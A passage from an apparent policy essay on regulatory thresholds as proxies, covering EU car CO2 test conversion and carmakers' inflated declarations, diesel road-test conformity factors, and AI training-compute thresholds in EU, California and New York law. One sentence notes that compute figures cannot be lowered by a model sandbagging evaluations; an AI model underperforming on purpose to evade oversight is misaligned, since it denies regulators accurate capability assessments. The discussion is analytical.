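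The latest revision changes what officials add up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on companies that use American chips over the internet through data centres in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to use advanced chips in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The firm adds that most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

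EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for certain data-centre access at 12 million TPP. No single chip comes near that figure, so it presumably applies to total computing power, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s. Such a limit addresses the weakness that clusters had exposed by 2000, but it also requires data-centre operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Exporters struggled with a similar task under the 1996 rules.

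## Car emissions: replacing the test on which legal limits rest

When the United States replaced its formula for computing power in 2006, it corrected the measure and loosened the limit at the same time. The European Union tried to keep these changes separate when it replaced its laboratory test for cars. In 2014, EU legislators required the new test's limits to be of "comparable stringency" to the old ones, so that the numbers could change but carmakers would need about the same effort to meet them.

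The limits apply to carbon dioxide (CO2), the main greenhouse gas in exhaust. A 2009 law gives each carmaker a target for the average emissions of the new cars it registers in the EU each year. The industry-wide target from 2020 was 95 grams per kilometre (g/km). A carmaker that misses its own target pays €95 per car for each g/km over it, so a company that registers a million cars pays €95 million for an excess of 1 g/km.

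### Preparing a car for the old test

In the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a car ran on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes while a driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds. Acceleration was gentle, and the average speed was about 34 km/h. Every model went through the same sequence, so buyers and regulators could compare cars easily.

The rules left many other test conditions open, and carmakers, often legally, chose the ones that suited them. They could inflate the tyres hard so that the car rolled more easily. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) notes that the old procedure did not specify tyre pressure for the track run in which engineers measured a car's resistance to motion. Carmakers could also start the test with a full battery, so that the engine burned no fuel to charge it. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for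 cars and vans*, an article from a German environmental research institute, adds that companies tuned gear changes and engine controls to the test. Each company also declared its own official CO2 value, which was typically about 4% below the measured one, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compares official values with the fuel use that German drivers record on the website Spritmonitor. The gap is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official value. The ICCT's older studies put it at about 8% for cars from 2001, but *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) now puts it at 4%. By 2016 it had reached 37%. The *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (European Commission, 2024) gives about 40% for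 2017.

The gap between laboratory and road emissions undermined the limits because it grew, not because it was large. If cars had always emitted 40% more on the road than in the laboratory, a 20% cut in the official figure would still have meant a 20% cut on the road. But *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) found that official emissions of cars with combustion engines fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while their emissions on the road fell by only 5.8%.

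### A harder test for the same effort

The replacement, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), lasts about 30 minutes and reaches higher speeds. It also specifies many of the conditions that the old test left open. For example, engineers must now use the lowest recommended tyre pressure when they measure a car's resistance to motion.

The same car usually gets a higher CO2 value on the new test, but how much higher depends on the car. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, estimated the average ratio of new values to old ones in advance. Its report *From NEDC to WLTP* (2017) puts the ratio between 1.1 and 1.4, with higher ratios for more efficient cars. For plug-in hybrids with a long electric range, the ratio could fall below 1. So no single equation could convert every car's value, whereas one equation had been enough for the HbA1c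 blood test.

Combustion cars' measured emissions were, on average, about 1.21 times as high on the new test as on the old one. If the EU had kept the limit at 95 g/km when it changed tests, carmakers would have had to reach about 79 g/km on the old test. The principle of "comparable stringency" ruled this out. The Oeko-Institut thought the principle delayed more effective regulation until after 2020, because carmakers got a more realistic test but no stricter limit. However, carmakers had planned their models years ahead for 95 g/km on the old test, and a change of method alone was a poor reason to make them cut emissions by a further 17%.

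The new limits also had to be comparable to the old ones, but the old test was easier in practice than on paper. The Commission decided to reproduce only the conditions that the old rules explicitly required. Where the rules did not specify a condition, it had to choose one. It assumed a battery at least 99% charged, which suited carmakers, but set tyre pressure midway between the lowest and highest permitted values, so they lost the benefit of very hard tyres.

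### Two values for every car

The new test applied to new models from September 2017 and to nearly all new cars from September 2018. But the Commission judged compliance by old-test values until the end of 2020, while authorities recorded values from both tests. It then switched to new-test values.

Testing every car twice would have been expensive, so the JRC wrote a simulation program called CO2MPAS. The Oeko-Institut describes how an approval worked:

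1. The carmaker declares a WLTP value and an NEDC value.
2. A laboratory runs the WLTP test and measures the car's emissions.
3. Officials check that the declared WLTP value is not much lower than the measured one.
4. CO2MPAS takes the data from the WLTP test and simulates what the old test would have given.
5. Officials check that the declared NEDC value is not much lower than the simulated one.

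The Commission expected to find errors in CO2MPAS, and it set rules for correcting them. It could release a new version every 1 September, or sooner after a serious malfunction. Results from earlier versions stayed valid, and authorities could use the previous version for up to two more months. Each signed report named the version that produced it. Carmakers therefore knew when the software might change and that a correction would not undo their existing approvals.

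The Commission also ordered a limited number of random physical tests. If a test showed that a company had declared an NEDC value more than 4% too low, or had supplied false input data, the Commission could raise that company's average for the whole year. All these safeguards targeted values that were too low.

### How to profit from the conversion

To set each company's target for 2021, the Commission used its averages from 2020:

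new target = (2020 WLTP average ÷ 2020 NEDC average) × old target

Suppose a carmaker has a target of 95 g/km under the old test, and its cars average 100 g/km on that test and 120 g/km on the new one. Its new target is (120 ÷ 100) × 95, or 114 g/km. The carmaker is about 5% over its limit on either test, as it should be if the conversion is neutral.

Now suppose the manufacturer inflates its 2020 WLTP average to 130 without changing its NEDC average. Its target becomes (130 ÷ 100) × 95, or 123.5. In 2021 it can report its true average of 120 and meet the target without improving any cars. With a target of 114, it would have owed a penalty for six grams, or €570 million on a million cars.

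The advantage would also have lasted, because the Commission had proposed to set later targets as percentage cuts from the 2021 level. The law requires a 15% cut starting in 2025 (EUR-Lex, 2025), which in the example would give a target of about 105 g/km instead of 97.

Carmakers could easily inflate the average. Officials checked only whether a declared WLTP value was too low, because carmakers had never had a reason to want a high one. CO2MPAS used the measured data and ignored the declared value, so a company could declare a high WLTP value and still receive a low NEDC value for the same car. The Oeko-Institut had warned of the incentive in a paper of October 2017, when the conversion rules were a few months old.

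In July 2018 the JRC reported that this was happening. In 114 sets of test data, declared WLTP values were on average 4.5% above the measured ones. The JRC also found some evidence that companies had set up cars differently for the two tests, to raise one result and lower the other. The campaign group T&E (Transport & Environment) reported that companies had used depleted batteries and adjusted gear changes to burn more fuel. T&E's *Documents reveal* calculates that, for a car that should measure 100 g/km, the test set-up raises the result to 105 and the declaration raises it to about 110. The French group PSA, which made Peugeots and Citroëns, denied any cheating, according to AFP's *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (2018).

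T&E (2018) suspected collusion because many countries tax cars by their CO2 value, so a company that inflated its values alone would have lost customers to its rivals. But the Oeko-Institut had already explained that a company that declared honest values would get a stricter target than its rivals and face higher costs until 2030. Each company therefore had a reason to inflate its values whatever the others did, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of a cartel.

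### Measured values instead of declared ones

The Commission concluded that inflated values in 2020 would "de facto reduce the level of ambition" of the targets for 2025 and 2030. Its officials suggested calculating future targets from measured emissions and requiring the same vehicle set-up in both tests. In December 2018, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* clarified the test conditions. Carmakers also had to report both measured and declared values for all cars registered in 2020, so that the Commission could calculate the difference.

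A 2019 law based the targets for 2025 and 2030 on the measured values. The targets for 2021 to 2024 still used declared values, so any inflation of those values that remained in 2020 helped carmakers for four years.

The industry-wide target for 2025 was 93.6 g/km on the new test. The old limit of 95 g/km was equivalent to about 110 g/km on that test, so the target was 15% stricter, even though the published figure fell by only 1.4 g/km.

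The remedy worked because the Commission acted before the base year of 2020. Once carmakers had built their plans on inflated targets, a correction would have taken away leeway they already had. The Commission could also get the measured values easily, since laboratories had been producing them all along.

### A smaller gap that is growing again

The new test brought official values much closer to emissions on the road. For cars built in 2018, Dornoff and colleagues found that the gap between the two was 32.7% for models approved on the old test and 7.7% for those approved on the new one. But the gap for models approved on the new test then grew every year, reaching 14.1% for cars built in 2022.

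ACEA, the European carmakers' association, objected that Spritmonitor users were not fully representative, as Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports. It pointed to a better source, the meters that new cars have had to carry since 2021 to record their fuel consumption and distance. Carmakers and governments pass the readings to the EU.

ACEA was right that Spritmonitor's users were not typical drivers, but the site's data understated the gap. Using meter data from about 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 18% for combustion cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. They think company cars explain much of the difference from Spritmonitor's figures. Company cars make up around 60% of new registrations in Europe but are rare on Spritmonitor, and earlier studies found that their gap was about 8 percentage points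 larger than that of private cars.

The meter data also make the growth look slower. In the same study, Díaz and colleagues recalculated the Spritmonitor gap for 2021 to 2023 and got only 11 to 12%, using the Commission's figures for how much CO2 a litre of fuel produces. Those figures are lower than the ICCT's old ones by 2.6% for petrol and 1.8% for diesel, and that difference alone reduces the gap from 14.1% to about 11% for petrol cars and 12% for diesel cars. Even the check on the official measure therefore depended on a conversion factor that researchers later revised.

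The Commission had expected some gap. It had assumed that road emissions were 40% above the old test values and that the new values would be 21% above the old ones, which implies a gap of about 16% (1.40 ÷ 1.21 − 1). The present gap of 19% is close to this, but if it keeps growing, the targets will again reduce emissions by less than they require on paper.

The 2019 law required the Commission to monitor road emissions and to assess, by 2026, a way of adjusting each carmaker's results from 2030. Dornoff and colleagues propose starting in 2027. In their example, a company's petrol cars average 80 g/km on the test. In the base years 2021 and 2022, the company's petrol cars emitted 12% more on the road than on the test, but this gap has since grown to an average of 18%, so the cars emit about 94.4 g/km on the road. Dividing this by 1.12 gives 84.3 g/km, the value the cars would have scored on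 the test if the gap had stayed at 12%. The proposal then adds an amount for excess emissions from earlier years, which brings the result to 87.7 g/km.

The first part of this adjustment keeps the test tied to what it is supposed to measure and removes most of the reward for tuning a car to do well in the laboratory. The second part is harder to defend as a correction of the measure, because it makes a company pay for cars that complied with the rules when they were sold. A company that knows about the charge in advance has less reason to object, however.

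### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains. Most of the error in their official emissions values comes from the utility factor, the share of the distance that regulators expect the car to cover on electricity. Suppose a car emits 160 g/km on its engine and nothing on its battery. With a utility factor of 0.85, its official value is 0.15 × 160, or 24 g/km. An owner who drives only half the distance on electricity emits 80 g/km.

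Owners charge plug-in hybrids much less than regulators assumed, so the cars emit more on the road than in the official test. Díaz and colleagues put the gap at 265% for cars registered in 2021 and 401% for those registered in 2023. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives the latest figures, for 2024, as 145 g/km on the road and 24 in the test. Ordinary combustion cars emitted 169, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

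The percentages exaggerate how fast the problem is growing because they are calculated relative to an official value that keeps falling. In T&E's figures, the gap rose from 386% to 500% in a year, while the excess in grams rose from 110 to 121. But a carmaker's target is set in official grams, so each plug-in hybrid it sells lowers its official average by far more than the car lowers actual emissions.

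The Commission adopted less generous utility factors in 2023, to take effect in two steps. The second was due on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission announced that it would postpone it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). The delay applies retroactively from 29 November, though the European Parliament and the member states can still object. The Commission said the delay would give carmakers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids, and the German carmakers' association welcomed it.

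The targets were converted when the test changed, but not for this correction. It would have raised the official emissions values of plug-in hybrids without raising the limits, making the law stricter for companies that sell many of them. Those companies had known this since 2023. A last-minute freeze also disadvantages any competitor that spent those years preparing for the correction.

### A road test for nitrogen oxides

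CO2 targets apply to the average across a company's cars, but every car must also meet limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The EU limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km). In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected laboratory tests and ran the full emission controls only during them. Many diesel cars from other makers also emitted several times the European limit on ordinary roads.

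The Commission had been developing a road test since 2011, and the scandal made it urgent. Engineers attach a portable analyser to the car's exhaust and drive in normal traffic. Software can't easily recognise this test, but the portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's, and traffic and weather vary. The Commission therefore kept the limit of 80 in the law but let cars pass the road test with readings up to that limit multiplied by a "conformity factor".

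| New models from | Conformity factor | Highest reading that passes (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020, as first planned | 1.5 | 120 |
| January 2020, as applied | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had trouble meeting EU standards for clean air, took the Commission to court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for them and annulled the factors. The European Parliament and the member states had set the limit of 80 and had authorised the Commission to adjust only non-essential elements of the law, such as test procedures. The Court considered the limit an essential element. It accepted that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but with a difference this large, nobody could tell from a road test whether a car met the limit.

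Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, so the annulment never took effect. In January 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the ruling because the cities had no right to bring the case. Only those whom a regulation directly concerns can challenge it in this way. The cities had argued that this regulation directly concerned them because it stopped them from banning cars that passed the road test, but the Court held that they remained free to restrict traffic to protect their air. The Court did not decide whether the Commission had changed the limit.

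### When an allowance for error changes the law

The conformity factors allowed readings to exceed the limit of 80 by a set margin. Such a margin changes the law when it allows readings too high for measurement error to explain.

By this standard, the factor of 2.1 combined an allowance for measurement error with a looser limit. The Commission justified the later factor of 1.5 by the uncertainty of the portable equipment, which it put at up to half the 80 mg/km limit, or 40 mg/km. A car with a reading of 150 therefore emitted at least 110, which was over the limit, yet it passed until 2020. The Commission allowed the extra 48 mg/km, from 120 to 168, to give carmakers time to redesign their cars. That may have been sensible, but it was a decision about how strict the limit should be, and the General Court had good reason to say that it belonged to the legislators.

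In the Commission's defence, no road test had existed before, and a car that emitted 168 mg/km was far cleaner than many on sale. The road test therefore made the law stricter in practice, although the factors loosened the legal limit. The Commission may have exceeded its powers even if it was right that the road test improved the air.

The remaining allowance, from 80 to 120, was easier to justify, and later events support the Commission. As the equipment improved and the JRC reviewed its accuracy, the factor fell to 1.43 and then to 1.10. The Commission published a number and revised it when the evidence changed, unlike the 1974 nuclear test treaty's drafters, who had excused slight breaches without giving a number.

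A carmaker that knew readings of up to 114 would pass could build cars that actually emitted 95, and few would fail. But if 50 cars averaged 95, that would be strong evidence that its cars exceed the limit, even if every one had passed.

After its defeat in the General Court, the Commission asked the Parliament and the member states in 2019 to write the conformity factors into the law. This would have settled who was responsible for the extra leniency, but each later correction would have required a slower procedure. EU legislators faced the same choice over the thresholds for AI models, and they gave the Commission power to amend them.

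## Training compute as the trigger in AI law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models. They must evaluate each such model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. No agreed test could identify these models, so legislators used training compute as a proxy. The Act presumes a model is capable enough for these duties to apply if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

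### Estimating training compute

A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. In danielxmed's tutorial *Scaling Laws*, the usual approximation for training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

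DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to notes by Glenn Lockwood. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ operations, which is about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number of parameters used per token.

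An outsider who doesn't know N or D can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Epoch AI, a research group, uses these quantities to estimate training costs. For Nvidia's H800 chip, it uses a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and assumes that developers achieve 15 to 35% of it in pretraining. If a journalist learns that a company ran 10,000 of these chips for 60 days, the estimate ranges from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the journalist can't tell whether the model is above the EU's threshold.

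### Why lawmakers chose it

Developers reserve chips well before they start training, so they can estimate in advance how much compute a model will need. The AI Act's preamble gives this as the reason companies can notify regulators before training ends. A capability evaluation, by contrast, can begin only when there is a model to evaluate.

Training compute also seems hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same counting rule. Two engineers with the same training records should then arrive at nearly the same total, however good they are at elicitation, and a model cannot lower the figure by sandbagging. However, the AI Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, whereas California's definition mentions later training but not data generation. A model trained largely on another model's output could therefore have a different total under each rule.

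The case for training compute as a valid measure of capability rests on the observation that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Goodhart's original warning was that observed patterns like this tend to break down once they are used for control.

### What Article 51 allows to change

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evaluators are to judge these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also classify a model this way if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is only presumed to have high impact capabilities, so the Act uses compute as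 a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

The procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 52*:

1. The provider, meaning the company that offers the model, notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will.
2. With that notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
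3. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its classification and the duties apply.
4. The Commission may also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It uses criteria in an annex to the Act, which include benchmark results and numbers of users.
5. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

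Much of this can change without a new law:

| Provision | What can change | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact test | The benchmarks and indicators for judging models | Commission, by delegated act |
| Presumption | The figure of 10²⁵ | Commission, by delegated act |
| Rebuttal | The status of one model above the line | Provider argues, Commission decides |
| Designation | The status of one model below the line | Commission |
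| Annex XIII | The criteria for designation | Commission, by delegated act |

A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts under a power the legislators gave it. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. This avoids the main legal problem with the conformity factors for diesel cars, because the legislators expressly gave the Commission power over the compute threshold.

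The rebuttal and designation rules correct errors one model at a time, so they affect other models less than changing the threshold would. But Article 52 treats providers differently: the provider of a designated model can request reassessment every six months, while a provider whose model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP can contest its classification only when it notifies the Commission. A model that exceeded the threshold and was near the frontier in 2024 may be far behind it two years later, but its provider cannot contest the classification again under the article. The Commission could release such models from the presumption by raising the threshold, but that would also release any newer, more capable models between the old threshold and the new one.

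### The argument over 10²⁵

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by mid-2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. Article 52 already contained such a mechanism for exceptional cases, so they presumably wanted one that was easier to use. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025.

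In October the JRC published six studies for the Commission. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), their subjects included the compute threshold, safety benchmarks, a model's reach as a sign of risk, changes in a model's behaviour, and ways to identify high-impact capabilities. The Commission was therefore examining what might supplement the compute threshold as well as where to set it.

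LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. This order is awkward because it is hard to say whether 10²⁵ is too low without first deciding which risks or capabilities the threshold should cover.

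In April the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months, and described the dispute as a conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. An exact count would require the companies' own records, because outsiders' estimates are often several times too high or too low.

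The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. The Commission's amended text of Article 51 still sets the training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

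So the threshold became enforceable while it was under review, at the value legislators had chosen in 2023. Companies at least knew what the threshold was. But a quick amendment procedure does not help much if the people who control it disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold, and the wording of Article 51 allows for such disagreement. Under that article, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", with algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware given as examples of relevant developments.

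Those two developments can require opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability has to fall. As hardware improves, operations get cheaper and more companies cross the threshold, so one meant to catch only the few leading models has to rise. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the best ones available, which favours raising the threshold. A regulator worried about models helping people make weapons would want to lower it, because that help is just as dangerous once ordinary models can give it.

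### The American line of 10²⁶

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because a narrow model might be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Both thresholds were interim, and the order directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but had not completed it when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

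The figure survived in state law.

| Rule | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which the California Department of Technology defines as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing power. A company can therefore be covered before it reaches that threshold. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million,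 so a small company that trains one very large model is exempt from them.

An earlier version of California's bill let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers were covered, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators removed this power and instead told the Department of Technology to make annual recommendations. They also excluded all models below the compute threshold. Only the legislature can now change that threshold, whatever the department recommends.

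The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Its recommendations should keep the definitions in line with technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and the decision should be simple and verifiable by outsiders, according to considerations reproduced by CounselStack.

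These requirements are sensible for a legal threshold, but they concern notice and agreement more than validity. A capability evaluation would fail the first because it can only be run on a finished or nearly finished model. The department could therefore follow all three and keep recommending compute even after compute had become a poor guide to capability.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a cost test as well. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of such a model, a method called distillation, if the computing cost over $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including its $500 million revenue threshold. An office in the state's Department of Financial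 Services will oversee the act.

Illinois has since passed a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares with the other two in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A bill in Michigan used spending alone, covering any company that had spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a spending threshold loosens without being amended. The foundation recommends that states align their definitions with common standards, so that developers do not face a dozen different ones. However, an error in a common threshold would affect every state.

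### Why compute tells less than it did

Compute predicts capability best among models built in the same way, and developers keep changing how they build them. In 2020 researchers led by Jared Kaplan concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model and relatively little on more data. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fitted that advice. Its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, nearly as many as Chinchilla's. But Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, performed better, even though a compute threshold would have treated the two models as nearly equal.

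Developers have also moved effort from pretraining to later stages. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies trained existing models to reason through problems at length. For a time, this brought gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs "for a tiny fraction of the cost". The AI Act and SB 53 both include this later training in the compute total, but they weight every operation equally. If a billion operations of reinforcement learning improve a model more than a billion operations of pretraining, two models with equal totals may differ greatly in ability.

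The precision of the arithmetic causes a similar problem. Chips can perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, but each operation counts once either way. American export rules for AI chips, by contrast, multiply operations by bit length.

Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the finished model. A user can let a model work on a question for longer, or have it attempt the question a hundred times and keep the best answer. This may improve its results a great deal without changing its training compute. An evaluator can at least test the model with ample time and many attempts, but nobody can determine the effect from the training records.

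### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. He added that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. An Anthropic colleague then clarified that the figures included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. The figures therefore cover nearly the same computation that California's law counts.

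In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that it expected future models to be much bigger (Willison, 2025). If that expectation had held, leading models would soon have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP, and it would have been a reasonable threshold.

A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, so its release does not require a transparency report. If California counts compute as Kaplan does, most of the Claude models of 2026 are exempt from that requirement. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the LessWrong discussion, thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably qualify. But a rival that reached the same abilities using only training runs below the threshold would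 have no duties under this law.

Kaplan's statement is less of a problem for the EU's threshold. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations is below the American threshold but used five times the European one. Anthropic has not said how many of its models took less than 10²⁵, so the EU's threshold may miss some of them, but it probably covers most. Raising it tenfold to match the American figure would have been a natural response to the complaints of 2025, but if the Commission had done so, the presumption would no longer have covered some frontier models.

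The statement also weakens an argument against a lower threshold in the United States. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later it emerged that some frontier models exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten.

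His separate concern about smaller developers is stronger. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about the H800, 10²⁵ operations take 8 million to 19 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $16 million to $37 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A low threshold would therefore cover companies with few lawyers and no safety department, unless it came with an exemption like California's revenue test.

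After Kaplan's remark about public estimates, Nesov cut his estimate of the pretraining compute for the Claude Opus 4 models from about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to around a quarter of that. He had worked out the first figure carefully from prices, hardware and likely profit margins, yet it wrongly put the models above the American threshold. Developers can easily calculate training compute, but it is hard for anyone else to check, and SB 53 calls for definitions that outsiders can verify. A regulator would need access to training records or data centre operators to verify a developer's figure.

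Some proposed international agreements depend on such checks, since they would limit AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN thought the statement was bad news for these proposals, because a dangerous model might need less compute than the monitors were watching for. Nesov was less alarmed. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest models still took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that the better methods of 2026 might reduce this to 10²⁶ for the same ability. That would still be a large training run, but each such improvement makes a fixed monitoring limit less useful.

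### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can treat compute as a first filter that picks out a small number of models for proper evaluation, without claiming that it measures danger. Many false alarms are acceptable if the evaluation that follows is cheap and clears harmless models quickly. Compute suits this role because it gives early notice and a simple way to exempt the thousands of developers who train small models. Compute also remains relevant, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

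A filter must not miss the models it is meant to find. On Kaplan's figures, a threshold of 10²⁶ already misses such models when a law applies it model by model. The threshold works better for identifying companies, because a developer that trains one model above it comes under the law even if its other models are smaller.

The EU's lower threshold still works as a filter, but it won't indefinitely. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, about the gain Nesov attributed to the methods of 2026. Matching a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after, which would no longer exceed the threshold. To keep covering models with that level of ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year or two.

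The EU can also cover a capable model below the compute threshold by designating it, provided that the Commission or its scientific panel notices it. California has no equivalent, because its legislators excluded models below the threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. If a capable model there is trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, officials can only advise the legislature to change the law.

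The AI Act does not quite fit the filter argument either. A model that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP acquires the full set of duties unless its provider wins an exceptional rebuttal. A false alarm can therefore be expensive, which gives the French and German complaint some force. But raising the threshold would reduce false alarms at the expense of more misses, and misses are now the more serious problem. A better answer would be to keep the threshold low, require only a short evaluation of models that cross it, and impose the remaining duties on models that prove capable. The Commission could make the rebuttal easier in practice, but separating the duties would probably require a new law.

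California is still deciding how to put its law into effect. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) includes the question of which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. In November the Governor of California announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight". The Department of Technology's recommendations on the definitions are due less than a month after Kaplan's statement. The department could propose a lower compute threshold, a power to designate individual models, or both. If it follows the European example and relies on evaluation to correct the threshold's errors, the state will need capability tests good enough to decide a company's legal duties.

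## Dangerous-capability tests in AI companies' safety policies

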